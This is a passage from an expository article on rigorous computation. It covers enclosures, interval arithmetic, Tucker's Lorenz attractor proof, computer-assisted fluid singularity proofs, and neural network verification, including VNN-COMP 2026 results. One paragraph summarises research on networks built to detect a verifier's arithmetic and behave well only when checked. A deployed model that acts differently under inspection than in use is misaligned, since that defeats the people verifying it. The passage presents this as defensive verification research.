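Such an estimate can be completely wrong. For x′ = sin²(20πt) with x(0) = 0, Euler's method with steps of 0.1 or 0.05 evaluates the right-hand side only at times when it is zero. Both runs give x = 0 at time 1, so the estimated error is zero, but the true value is ½. A numerical method can even return a value where the solution no longer exists. For y′ = y² + x² with y(0) = 0, Euler's method with steps of 0.1 gives y ≈ 9.7 at x = 2.1, although the solution becomes infinite at x ≈ 2.003.

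An enclosure is a computed set that provably contains the true value, output or trajectory. For x′ = −x, the method described below proves that x(0.1) lies between 0.9045 and 0.905. An estimate such as 0.9025 ± 0.0025 is not an enclosure, because its error range is an informed guess.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and their difference is [a − d, b − c]. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. Under each rule, combining any number from the first interval with any number from the second always gives a result in the new interval.

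Computers store a limited number of digits, so rounding can break this guarantee. With three decimals, 1/3 becomes 0.333, and the interval [0.333, 0.333] does not contain 1/3. Outward rounding prevents this by rounding the lower end down and the upper end up, which gives [0.333, 0.334]. The same arithmetic can bound the outputs of a neural network, and LeanCert, a library for the proof assistant Lean, includes verified rules for doing so.

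The main weakness of interval arithmetic is that it treats every occurrence of a variable as independent. If x lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] for x − x, which is correct but far too wide, since x − x is always 0.

### One step of a rigorous solver

A rigorous solver first looks for a box that contains the trajectory for the whole step. For x′ = −x, starting from x = 1 with step size h = 0.1, the box [0.9, 1] works. While x is in this box, it falls at a rate between 0.9 and 1, so during the step it can't rise above 1 or fall below 0.9.

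For a general equation x′ = f(x), the solver proposes a box B and uses interval arithmetic to compute the range f(B) of possible rates. For a step of length h, it then checks that the starting set plus [0, h] times f(B) lies inside B. If so, no trajectory can leave B during the step. If not, the solver tries a larger box or a shorter step. For y′ = y² + x², the check always fails on a step that includes the point near x = 2.003 where the solution blows up, so a rigorous solver cannot step past that point and return a number like 9.7.

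The second part of the step bounds the truncation error, which is the error that comes from treating the rate as constant. By Taylor's theorem,

x(h) = x(0) + h·x′(0) + (h²/2)·x″(τ)

for some unknown moment τ during the step. For x′ = −x, the second derivative x″ equals x, so it lies in the box [0.9, 1] whatever τ is. The last term is therefore between 0.0045 and 0.005. Adding Euler's value of 0.9 gives the enclosure [0.9045, 0.905].

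The next step starts from this interval instead of a single number, so the weakness of interval arithmetic starts to matter. Computing x − 0.1x term by term turns [0.9045, 0.905] into [0.814, 0.81455], which is 1.1 times as wide. After 100 such steps, at time 10, the interval would be nearly 14,000 times as wide, although the true trajectories would be about 22,000 times closer together. Writing the expression as 0.9x removes the problem. For equations that can't be rewritten this way, solvers follow the midpoint of the interval and use the derivative of f to bound how far the other points can be from it.

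### The wrapping effect

With two or more variables, enclosures can grow even if the solver evaluates every formula exactly. The frictionless spring x″ = −x shows why. In a plot of position x against velocity v, every state moves around a circle because x² + v² is constant. A small square of starting states rotates without changing size or shape.

Suppose each step of the solver turns the square by 45 degrees and then encloses the result in a new square with horizontal and vertical sides. The new square must reach the corners of the tilted one, so its side is √2 times as long. After eight steps, the true square has made a full turn and is back where it began, but the side of the solver's box has grown by a factor of (√2)⁸ = 16. Mathematicians call this growth the wrapping effect.

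Shorter steps make the box grow more over each full turn. A step that rotates the box through a small angle h multiplies its side by cos h + sin h, which is about 1 + h. With 16 steps per full turn, the side grows 72-fold, and the factor approaches e^(2π), about 535, as the steps shrink. The energy argument proves in one line that the spring's motion stays bounded forever, but this solver's box would be too large to give a useful bound after a few swings.

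Affine arithmetic reduces the wrapping effect by tracking how the errors in different variables are related. It writes each variable as a central value plus multiples of error symbols ε₁, ε₂, …, each ranging between −1 and 1. For example, the square of starting states can be written as x = ε₁ and v = ε₂. After a turn of 45 degrees, x = (ε₁ + ε₂)/√2 and v = (ε₂ − ε₁)/√2. After a second 45-degree turn, x = ε₂ and v = −ε₁, which is the true square, with no growth apart from rounding. The expression x − x also equals exactly 0.

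Multiplication still loses information. If x = ε₁, then x² lies between 0 and 1, and affine arithmetic represents it as ½ + ½ε₃, where ε₃ is a new symbol with no connection to ε₁. Many such symbols accumulate in long computations and in some proofs about transformers. Merging them saves time but widens the enclosure again.

Taylor models keep a polynomial in the starting values, plus a small interval for everything the polynomial leaves out. They would store x² as ε₁² itself, so they can follow a set of states that bends as it moves. Their drawback is the number of terms, since a polynomial of degree six in six variables has up to 924 and the solver needs one polynomial for each variable.

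A third remedy is to cut a box into smaller ones and follow each separately. For x between 0 and 1, plain interval arithmetic bounds x − x² by [−1, 1]. Treating the two halves separately narrows the bound to [−0.5, 0.75], and further cuts bring it as close as we like to the true range, [0, 0.25]. Halving every side of a box in n dimensions produces 2ⁿ pieces, so this remedy works best when there are few variables.

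None of these methods can give a useful long-range forecast of a chaotic system from an imprecisely known starting point. An enclosure must contain every trajectory that starts in the given set, and in a chaotic system those trajectories separate. In the loop built from the tent network T, small errors double at almost every step, so following a trajectory for 1,000 steps would require knowing the starting point to about 300 decimal places.

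### Tucker's proof of the Lorenz attractor

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz introduced the best-known chaotic differential equation in 1963, as a crude model of the atmosphere:

x₁′ = −10x₁ + 10x₂, x₂′ = 28x₁ − x₂ − x₁x₃, x₃′ = −(8/3)x₃ + x₁x₂.

In simulations, almost every trajectory ends up circling two equilibria, at x₁ = x₂ = ±√72 and x₃ = 27. It spirals outwards around one, crosses to the other after an irregular number of turns, and never seems to repeat. The volume of a set of starting states shrinks almost a million-fold in each unit of time, yet nearby trajectories separate exponentially, because the set stretches in one direction while it collapses in others. A strange attractor is a bounded set that draws in nearby trajectories and on which trajectories separate exponentially.

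For decades nobody could prove that the Lorenz equations have a strange attractor. John Guckenheimer devised a geometric model of the flow, which mathematicians came to understand well, but only because they had built the required large-scale behaviour into its definition. Steven Smale included the question of whether the original equations behave like the model as number 14 on his list of problems for the twenty-first century. Tucker (2002), in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, proved that they do by combining interval computations with conventional analysis.

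Tucker first replaces continuous motion with a sequence of points by recording where a trajectory crosses the plane x₃ = 27 from above. The return map R takes each such point to the next, so a question about curves in three dimensions becomes one about repeatedly applying a map of a plane region.

Next, Tucker chooses a region N in the plane, made of many small rectangles, and computes where each rectangle returns. His program moves a rectangle a short way to a new plane, using Euler's method with a proved error bound and outward rounding. It then encloses the image in a new rectangle and repeats the step. Each new plane is perpendicular to the direction in which the state is moving fastest. When a rectangle grows too large, the program cuts it up and follows the pieces separately. The equations are unchanged if x₁ and x₂ both change sign, so Tucker needs to follow the rectangles in only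 half of N. The computation ends when the program has checked that every piece of every rectangle returns inside N.

A finite computation can prove a statement about all time because every trajectory that starts in N comes back to N. Each enclosure follows a trajectory for at most one return, but the same result then applies to every later return. The region N is the same type of certificate as the interval from 0 to 1 for the tent network. It works because the program doesn't have to determine which rectangle a trajectory will be in after a thousand returns.

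Tucker also had to prove that trajectories separate, because boundedness alone doesn't make an attractor strange. He gave each rectangle a cone, a narrow fan of directions at least 5 degrees wide. To track how the return map turns and stretches small displacements, the program encloses the solutions of nine further equations for the partial derivatives. It checks that displacements within a cone land within the cone at the place where they return, and it computes a lower bound on how much each return stretches them. In some parts of the plane, a single return shrinks displacements in every direction, but earlier returns have stretched them enough to compensate, so small displacements in the cones still grow exponentially in the long run.

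A further argument shows that the stretching mixes the whole attractor together. Trajectories that start on a certain curve Γ in the plane run into the equilibrium at the origin and never return. A short line of starting points that crosses Γ splits in two, because the pieces on either side of Γ leave the origin in opposite directions. Although each split shortens the line, Tucker's bounds show that a piece more than doubles in length before it reaches Γ again, so the longer of the two pieces after the next split is longer than the original piece. Following the longer piece each time therefore gives longer and longer lines, until one spreads over the full length of the attractor.

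### The analysis near the origin

The numerical method fails at the same equilibrium. In coordinates that separate the directions of growth and decay, x₁ grows near the origin at a rate of about 11.8 times its size. Suppose a trajectory enters a cube of half-width 0.1 around the origin, at a distance d from the points whose trajectories run into the origin. It takes about ln(0.1/d)/11.8 units of time to leave. That time is only about 1 when d is a millionth, but it grows without limit as d shrinks, so no finite number of steps can cover all the trajectories that pass through the cube.

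Tucker therefore stops the computation when a rectangle reaches the cube, and uses theory to work out where it can leave. A second change of coordinates, very close to the identity, makes the equations almost linear. In those coordinates he can estimate the exit points, the stretching and the cones with explicit formulas, then return the results to the program. The hard part is proving that the infinite series for the change of coordinates converges on a large enough neighbourhood, because some of its terms have very small divisors. Tucker needed many of the coefficients explicitly, and long proofs by induction for the rest. According to *The Lorenz Attractor Exists*, both parts of the proof use interval arithmetic, so even this part is not done purely by hand.

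The attractor also survives small changes in the coefficients 10, 28 and 8/3, which matters if the equations are meant to describe a real system. This is plausible because the program checks strict inequalities and inclusions, not exact equalities. It confirms that returning rectangles lie strictly inside N, that returning cones lie strictly inside other cones, and that the stretching exceeds a threshold. A slight change in the coefficients moves each enclosure slightly, so these finitely many checks still succeed if the change is small enough. The analysis near the origin also depends on strict inequalities, between growth and decay rates of 11.8, 22.8 and 2.67. By contrast, the frictionless spring repeats its motion only because its energy is exactly constant, so with any friction the motion no longer repeats.

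Tucker's theorem implies that the long-run average of any continuous function of the state is the same for almost every starting point in the region that the attractor draws in. It doesn't give the position of a trajectory at a distant time, and forecasts of individual trajectories fail in this system.

### Verifying the verifier

Tucker's proof depends on the correctness of several C++ programs, and he found and fixed some bugs in them. *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (Immler, 2018) repeats the computation inside Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic). Immler wrote a new solver, proved in Isabelle that its enclosures always contain the true solutions, and ran it on Tucker's original input data.

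Besides being proved correct, the new solver differs from Tucker's by using Runge–Kutta methods, which are more accurate than Euler's, and affine arithmetic instead of plain intervals. Its enclosures are therefore zonotopes, symmetric shapes with flat faces that can tilt with the flow. Finding where a zonotope crosses the plane x₃ = 27 is much harder than finding where a box does, so Immler had to verify algorithms from computational geometry. The formal proof also had to include a theory of differential equations built from scratch, covering the existence and uniqueness of solutions and the derivatives of the return map.

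Immler's formal theorems state that trajectories return to N, that the cones map into one another, and that the required stretching occurs. The analysis inside the cube near the origin, which takes up more than half of Tucker's thesis, appears in Immler's paper only as an "informal theorem". Isabelle has therefore checked the part of the proof that is hardest for a human to check, but human readers must still verify the conventional mathematics near the origin.

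### Infinite speeds in fluids

Mathematicians have since extended rigorous computation to partial differential equations, where the unknown is a function of space as well as time. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity changes at every point, and the Euler equations do the same for a fluid without viscosity. Neither has a general closed-form solution. The best-known question about them, whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach an infinite speed in a finite time, is qualitative. In 2026, mathematicians working with AI systems proved that this can happen under both equations.

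One approach to the question is to look for a flow that keeps the same pattern while it shrinks and speeds up. The equation y′ = y² shows the idea in one dimension. Its solution y = 1/(T − t) becomes infinite at time T. If we track w = (T − t)·y instead of y, and measure time by s = −log(T − t), the equation becomes dw/ds = w² − w, and that solution becomes the equilibrium w = 1. Rescaling a flow's variables likewise turns the search for an infinite speed into a search for a finite pattern, which either stays fixed or repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

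A computer can find such a pattern only approximately, so the proof has to show that an exact one exists nearby. A proof that x² = 2 has a solution near 1.4 can work the same way. The function N(x) = x − (x² − 2)/2.8 maps the interval [1.40, 1.43] into [1.4139, 1.4143] and brings any two points of it more than 40 times closer together. Applying N repeatedly therefore converges to a single point where N(x) = x, and at that point x² is exactly 2. For a fluid, the unknown is an entire flow pattern, so the proof also has to bound the infinitely many coefficients that the computer leaves out. The New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster gave a talk on this approach in July 2026. According to its abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, the approach starts from high-precision numerical solutions and uses interval arithmetic to certify the error bounds.

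Without those bounds, even a very accurate numerical solution is not a proof. In September 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao discussed a candidate solution to the Euler equations that Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar had found with a neural network trained to satisfy the equations. It appeared numerically stable, but no one had rigorously proved its stability, and Tao thought a proof might take enormous computational and theoretical effort. Thomas Hou and Jiajie Chen completed a proof of that kind in 2022 for an Euler flow next to a solid wall, as Caltech's *Pushing the Boundaries of Fluid Equations* describes.

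*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) announced two proofs on 20 November that depend on computation to different extents. Levent Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved, with heavy use of AI, that a three-dimensional Euler flow can reach infinite speed with no outside force. They have also formalised the proof in Lean. Tao describes it as human-readable and mentions no numerical step. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations. According to Tao, they numerically computed an approximate pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, then used perturbation theory to convert it into an exact solution.

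Their Lean formalisation of the Navier–Stokes proof runs to about 600,000 lines. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, it assumes that a suitable numerical pattern exists. The evidence for that assumption consists of a data file and a separate check in interval arithmetic with 128-bit numbers. As of 21 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had published neither, only a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that will let readers check whether the file has been altered once it is published. Lean has therefore checked the reasoning from the pattern to the infinite speed, but the pattern's existence rests on error bounds computed outside Lean. This is almost the reverse of the Lorenz proof, in which the proof assistant checked the computation and human readers had to check part of the theory.

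*On the non-uniqueness of solutions of the axi-symmetric swirl-free Navier-Stokes equations, II* (November 2026) also uses computed bounds to prove a qualitative result, that two different solutions can have the same starting data. The mechanism resembles x′ = 2x/t, whose solutions x = ct² all start from 0 and then separate. In terms of s = log t, this equation becomes dx/ds = 2x, which has an unstable equilibrium at 0. Time 0 corresponds to s = −∞, so a deviation can grow at every moment and still have been zero at the start. The paper finds the same kind of instability in a Navier–Stokes flow. It also lists other computer-assisted proofs, including proofs that overhanging water waves exist and that a viscous flow between two plates is unstable.

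Machine-checking a proof establishes only the formal statement entered into the proof assistant. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026) records that, by September 2026, OpenAI had released Lean proofs of an Euler singularity without an outside force and a Navier–Stokes singularity with one. Allowing a force makes the Navier–Stokes problem easier in one respect, because we can choose the flow first and then define the force as whatever the equations require, as long as it stays smooth. OpenAI also published a written proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Hansen (2026) compares the two versions and argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system had translated the text into Lean, and Hansen gives several examples where such translations changed the meaning of a statement or proof. He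 also proves that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. His objection does not invalidate the formal theorem, but readers who want to rely on it have to read the formal statement itself.

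## Bounding a neural network's outputs over a set of inputs

A rigorous solver encloses the state of a differential equation after each time step, and a neural network verifier can similarly enclose the outputs of each layer. The computation always ends because a network has a fixed number of layers, but the network has far more variables than the Lorenz equations. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers.

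Verifying a neural network f means determining whether f(x) is in a set of allowed outputs for every input x in a given box. The box and the allowed set make up the specification, the precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A verifier can prove that f meets the specification, refute this with a counterexample (an input in the box whose output is not allowed), or reach no conclusion.

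The most common specification is local robustness, where the box contains every image whose pixels all lie within some small ε of those in a given photograph. The network assigns the label with the highest score, so the verifier has to prove that the correct label's score minus each other label's score stays above zero throughout the box. Adding a linear layer to the network makes these differences its outputs, so the verifier only needs a lower bound on each output.

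### One network, three methods

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has one input and two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the property to verify is y ≤ 1.5. The property holds because y = |x|, which never exceeds 1 on this interval, but a verifier has to establish this from the weights.

Interval arithmetic requires the least computation. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0, 1] and their sum lies in [0, 2]. The bound y ≤ 2 is correct but too weak to prove the property, because it allows for h₁ = h₂ = 1, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

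Linear bounds preserve information about how each neuron depends on x. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) lies on or below the line (z + 1)/2. Therefore h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (−x + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the x terms and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property. This is an example of a relaxation, which replaces the exact problem with a simpler one that allows all the same values and more, so any bound proved for it also holds for the original.

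We can also split the box at x = 0. If x is between 0 and 1, then h₂ = 0 and y = h₁ ≤ 1. If x is between −1 and 0, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂ ≤ 1. Interval arithmetic gives the exact maximum on each half.

### Interval and linear bounds in larger networks

Interval propagation repeats the first method layer by layer. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie between l and u, and split its weights W into their positive part W⁺ and negative part W⁻. The layer's outputs then lie between W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b, where b is the bias, because increasing an input with a negative weight decreases the output. Applying ReLU to both bounds gives the range of inputs to the next layer. The whole procedure takes a small multiple of the computation needed for one forward pass.

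These bounds can become very loose in deep networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) replaces linear bounds with interval bounds in some of the inner layers of classifiers for handwritten digits. This moved the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons. With six such layers, it moved them by up to 792, which made them too loose to compare the scores of two labels.

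Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss by expressing the bound in terms of the network's inputs. CROWN, the best-known method of this type, works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound on an output y that is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, CROWN replaces each neuron with a linear upper bound if its weight is positive and a linear lower bound if its weight is negative. The result is a linear function of the previous layer. Repeating this step back to the input gives a bound y ≤ a·x + c. This bound is largest over the box when each input takes its highest value if its coefficient is positive and its lowest if it is negative.

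The linear bounds on a neuron depend on the range [l, u] of the number z that enters its ReLU. If l ≥ 0, the neuron equals z, and if u ≤ 0, it equals 0, so neither case loses anything. Otherwise

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where the slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN finds the ranges with the same backward calculation, treating each neuron in turn as if it were the output.

The choice of λ can decide whether a proof succeeds, as with the tent network T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½). For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron equals x. The second has a negative weight, so an upper bound on T needs the lower bound λ(x − ½), which gives T ≤ (2 − 4λ)x + 2λ. With λ = 0 or λ = 1 this proves only T ≤ 2, but with λ = ½ it proves T ≤ 1, the exact maximum. For the lower bound on T, ReLU(x − ½) ≤ x/2 gives T ≥ 0. Together, the bounds give 0 ≤ T(x) ≤ 1, which proves that every trajectory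 of the tent loop that starts in this interval stays there forever.

The α-CROWN refinement adjusts the slope of every such neuron by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search can only make the bound looser.

### Branch and bound

Even with the best slopes, linear bounds can overestimate a network's maximum output. The network C(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½) clips its input to the range from 0 to ½, so its maximum for x between −1 and 1 is ½. The upper bound on the first neuron is (x + 1)/2, and the lower bound on the second is λ(x − ½). The best choice, λ = ½, gives C ≤ ¾, so these bounds cannot prove that C ≤ 0.6, even though it is true.

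Splitting at x = 0 closes the gap. For x ≤ 0, both neurons output 0. For x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs x, and choosing λ = 1 for the second gives C ≤ x − (x − ½) = ½.

Branch and bound automates this. The verifier computes a bound, and if the bound is too weak, it splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It keeps splitting the parts whose bounds are too weak until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. It can split the box of inputs in half, which works well when the network has few inputs. It can also split on a neuron, treating the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 of the neuron's input z separately, since ReLU is linear in each.

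β-CROWN uses the constraint z ≥ 0 by adding βz to the output, for some β ≥ 0, and bounding the sum over the whole box. Where z ≥ 0, the sum is at least as large as the output, so any upper bound on the sum is also an upper bound on the output. The verifier can tune β together with the slopes and doesn't have to solve a separate optimisation problem for each case. A graphics processor (GPU) can therefore bound thousands of cases at once.

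Interval propagation, CROWN and α-CROWN are sound but incomplete. Branch and bound over neurons is complete for ReLU networks, because n neurons give at most 2ⁿ cases and the verifier can solve each case's linear problem exactly. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that avoids exponential running times on the hardest networks. If the network uses smooth functions instead of ReLU, splitting makes each piece closer to linear, but never exactly linear. Branch and bound can then prove properties that hold by some margin, but may run forever on one that only just holds.

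### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition, in which 11 teams entered 13 tools. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, most of which have a single GPU.

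Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, often under two minutes. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for running out of time or answering "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are correct. The organisers group instances into benchmarks and rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

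α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods described above, won the main track of 24 benchmarks with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, it also won every year from 2021 to 2024. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points and no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. PyRAT came third with 1,814 points. It encloses each layer's outputs in zonotopes, the tilted shapes that Immler used for the Lorenz equations. NeuralSAT came fourth with 1,726. It uses a technique from logic solvers to record combinations of neuron states that cannot occur and skip every case containing them.

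Of the 3,373 instances in the main track, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 and refuted 1,182. It settled every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. The table gives its results on twelve benchmarks. The last column combines timeouts, errors and "unknown" answers.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
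| Malware classifiers | 0.1–1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Database and video-streaming predictors | 0.03–37 million | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generators with five inputs | 0.5–68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
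| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers trained to be verifiable | – | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vision transformers | 0.07–0.08 million | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The overall success rate of 94 per cent depends heavily on the choice of instances. Almost a third of them come from the sentence classifiers, which have only 128 hidden neurons each. Other benchmarks are deliberately hard. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the proposers removed the images that plain CROWN could verify.

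The results of SuperSimple, an entry that does not branch, suggest how much branching contributes. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples by repeatedly adjusting an input to move the output toward a violation. If that fails, it tries CROWN and α-CROWN, then stops. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. It settled 149 of 150 instances on malware classifiers. On networks altered so that more of their neurons need splitting, it proved 28 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 96.

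The results for image classifiers trained to be verifiable cover complete test sets, which makes them more informative about everyday use. Before the competition, the proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The most accurate network labelled 85.4 per cent of its test images correctly. For 60.3 per cent, the verifier proved that no change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel would alter the correct label. It timed out on another 14.3 per cent, so the share of robust images could be between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labelled 57.7 per cent of the images correctly, and the verifier certified 34.6 per cent as robust to changes of that size.

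### Who checks the proofs?

The competition checks counterexamples by running the network on them, but tools don't have to supply a proof when they declare a property true. The organisers usually learn that such a verdict is wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values and declares the property proved if none of them violates it. Its author describes these verdicts as unsound, but the competition gave it credit for 204 of them. On one benchmark of 60 instances, it tied for first place with sound verifiers.

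The vision transformer benchmark raises a similar problem. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and Vibecheck 111. The benchmark's proposers had filtered out images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its perfect score might reflect a real advance or a fault in the tool, and the competition results don't show which.

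Some benchmarks address this by using instances with known answers. One consists of logic puzzles translated into networks, half of them solvable. Another hides counterexamples where the usual searches are unlikely to find them. On this second benchmark, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN one, though the organisers penalise missing counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts. They eventually want to require a checkable proof for every property that a tool declares true.

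### How large the verified networks are

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, a standard image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties specified for VGG-16. These properties vary widely in strength, since some allow only one pixel to change and others allow every pixel to change.

A large parameter count doesn't always make verification hard. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input box into small pieces. One input specifies the distance to a car, the network generates an image of the car, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the specified distance. Other benchmarks test whether a predicted solution for a power grid violates the grid's physical limits, or whether a database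 predictor's error stays within bounds.

The vision transformers are tiny by comparison, with at most 76,000 parameters in two or three layers, yet they had more unsettled instances than any other benchmark. They label only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly, and the proofs allow each pixel to change by just one brightness level out of 255. The architecture is part of the difficulty, because a transformer's attention mechanism multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, then applies softmax, a function that converts scores into proportions. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) identifies these products as a major source of loose bounds. For example, if p and q both lie between 0 and 1, the tightest linear bounds allow their product to be anything from 0 to ½ when p = q = ½, although it is actually ¼. Splitting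 narrows this gap but never removes it, whereas one split makes a ReLU exactly linear.

It is hard to say how fast verifiers are improving. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), methods based on enclosures had already handled networks with up to a million neurons in more than thirty layers, mostly to prove the robustness of image classifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) still describes anything beyond a few million neurons as a challenge. α,β-CROWN won the 2025 verification competition, settling 2,575 instances in the main track, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). It won again in 2026 and settled 3,164, but the main track had grown from 16 benchmarks to 24, so the increase doesn't measure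 progress.

Standard tools must fit the whole calculation into one GPU's memory, which limits the size of the networks they can handle. To spread the calculation over several GPUs, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques used to train large models, and tested them on two GPUs. The first splits both the weights and the bound calculations. It cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes for a network with a single hidden layer and about a billion weights, though they used this network only to measure memory. In deeper networks it relies on interval bounds for some inner layers, which caused the large loss of precision described earlier. The second technique stores the weights in pieces and reassembles each layer when needed. It produced the same bounds as a single GPU and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks.

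This second technique saved almost nothing once the verifier began to branch, because the weights no longer took up most of the memory. A digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights needed about 1.5 gigabytes for the adjustable slopes, since every case needs its own slope for every neuron. A CIFAR-100 classifier with 95 megabytes of weights needed 4.6 gigabytes in total.

By 2025, some language models with published weights had about a trillion parameters, 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer. If memory use stayed at 50 times the size of the weights, verifying such a model would take roughly 200 terabytes, or about 4,000 GPUs of the kind Vorobyov and Ilyushin used. Large training clusters have more than that, so memory alone might not rule it out. Loose bounds are probably the bigger obstacle, because bounds can get looser with every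 layer and verifiers already have trouble with transformers of two or three layers.

Of the networks in the competition, the sentence classifiers come closest to handling language. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only the small classifier that reads the list. The box contains the lists for a sentence and its paraphrases, but also many lists that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof therefore covers the known paraphrases but does not establish how the language model would convert a new one.

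### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and it rounds after every operation. The result can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 is 0, because the first sum rounds back down to 16,777,216. Subtracting before adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1. Outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, keeps a verifier's bounds on the real-number output valid despite its own rounding errors, but the deployed network's output may still fall outside those bounds.

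In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) attack verifiers with networks built to detect the precision and order of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a network can behave well in the arithmetic that the verifier assumes and badly on the machine that runs it. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argue that bounding the output a machine actually computes is much harder than bounding the ideal output. Their networks were designed to deceive, so the results don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. They matter most when a user verifies a network from an untrusted supplier.

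Rounding also affects scoring in the competition. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to a millionth. The second scoring raised SobolBox's count of wrong answers from 55 to 437, CORA's from 2 to 20 and NNV's from 0 to 19, because it accepted counterexamples to more of the properties these tools had declared true. α,β-CROWN had no wrong answers under either scoring.

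A tolerance can make a true property look false. For the earlier network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the property y ≤ 1.00005 is true for all x between −1 and 1. But with an input tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1.0001 counts as being in the box, and its output of 1.0001 appears to refute the property.

The 2026 rules therefore require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the specified box. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. If the output clearly violates the property, any tool that declared the property true loses points. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still receives full points, but tools that declared the property true lose nothing. In the example, x = 1 is in the second category because its output of 1 is 0.00005 short of a violation.

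Contradictory answers can therefore both earn full points, and this appears to have happened on a benchmark of 50 instances about adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and refuted 16, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each refuted 17. None received a penalty, so at least one property counted as both true and false. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that no fixed reference software can settle such borderline cases for every machine.

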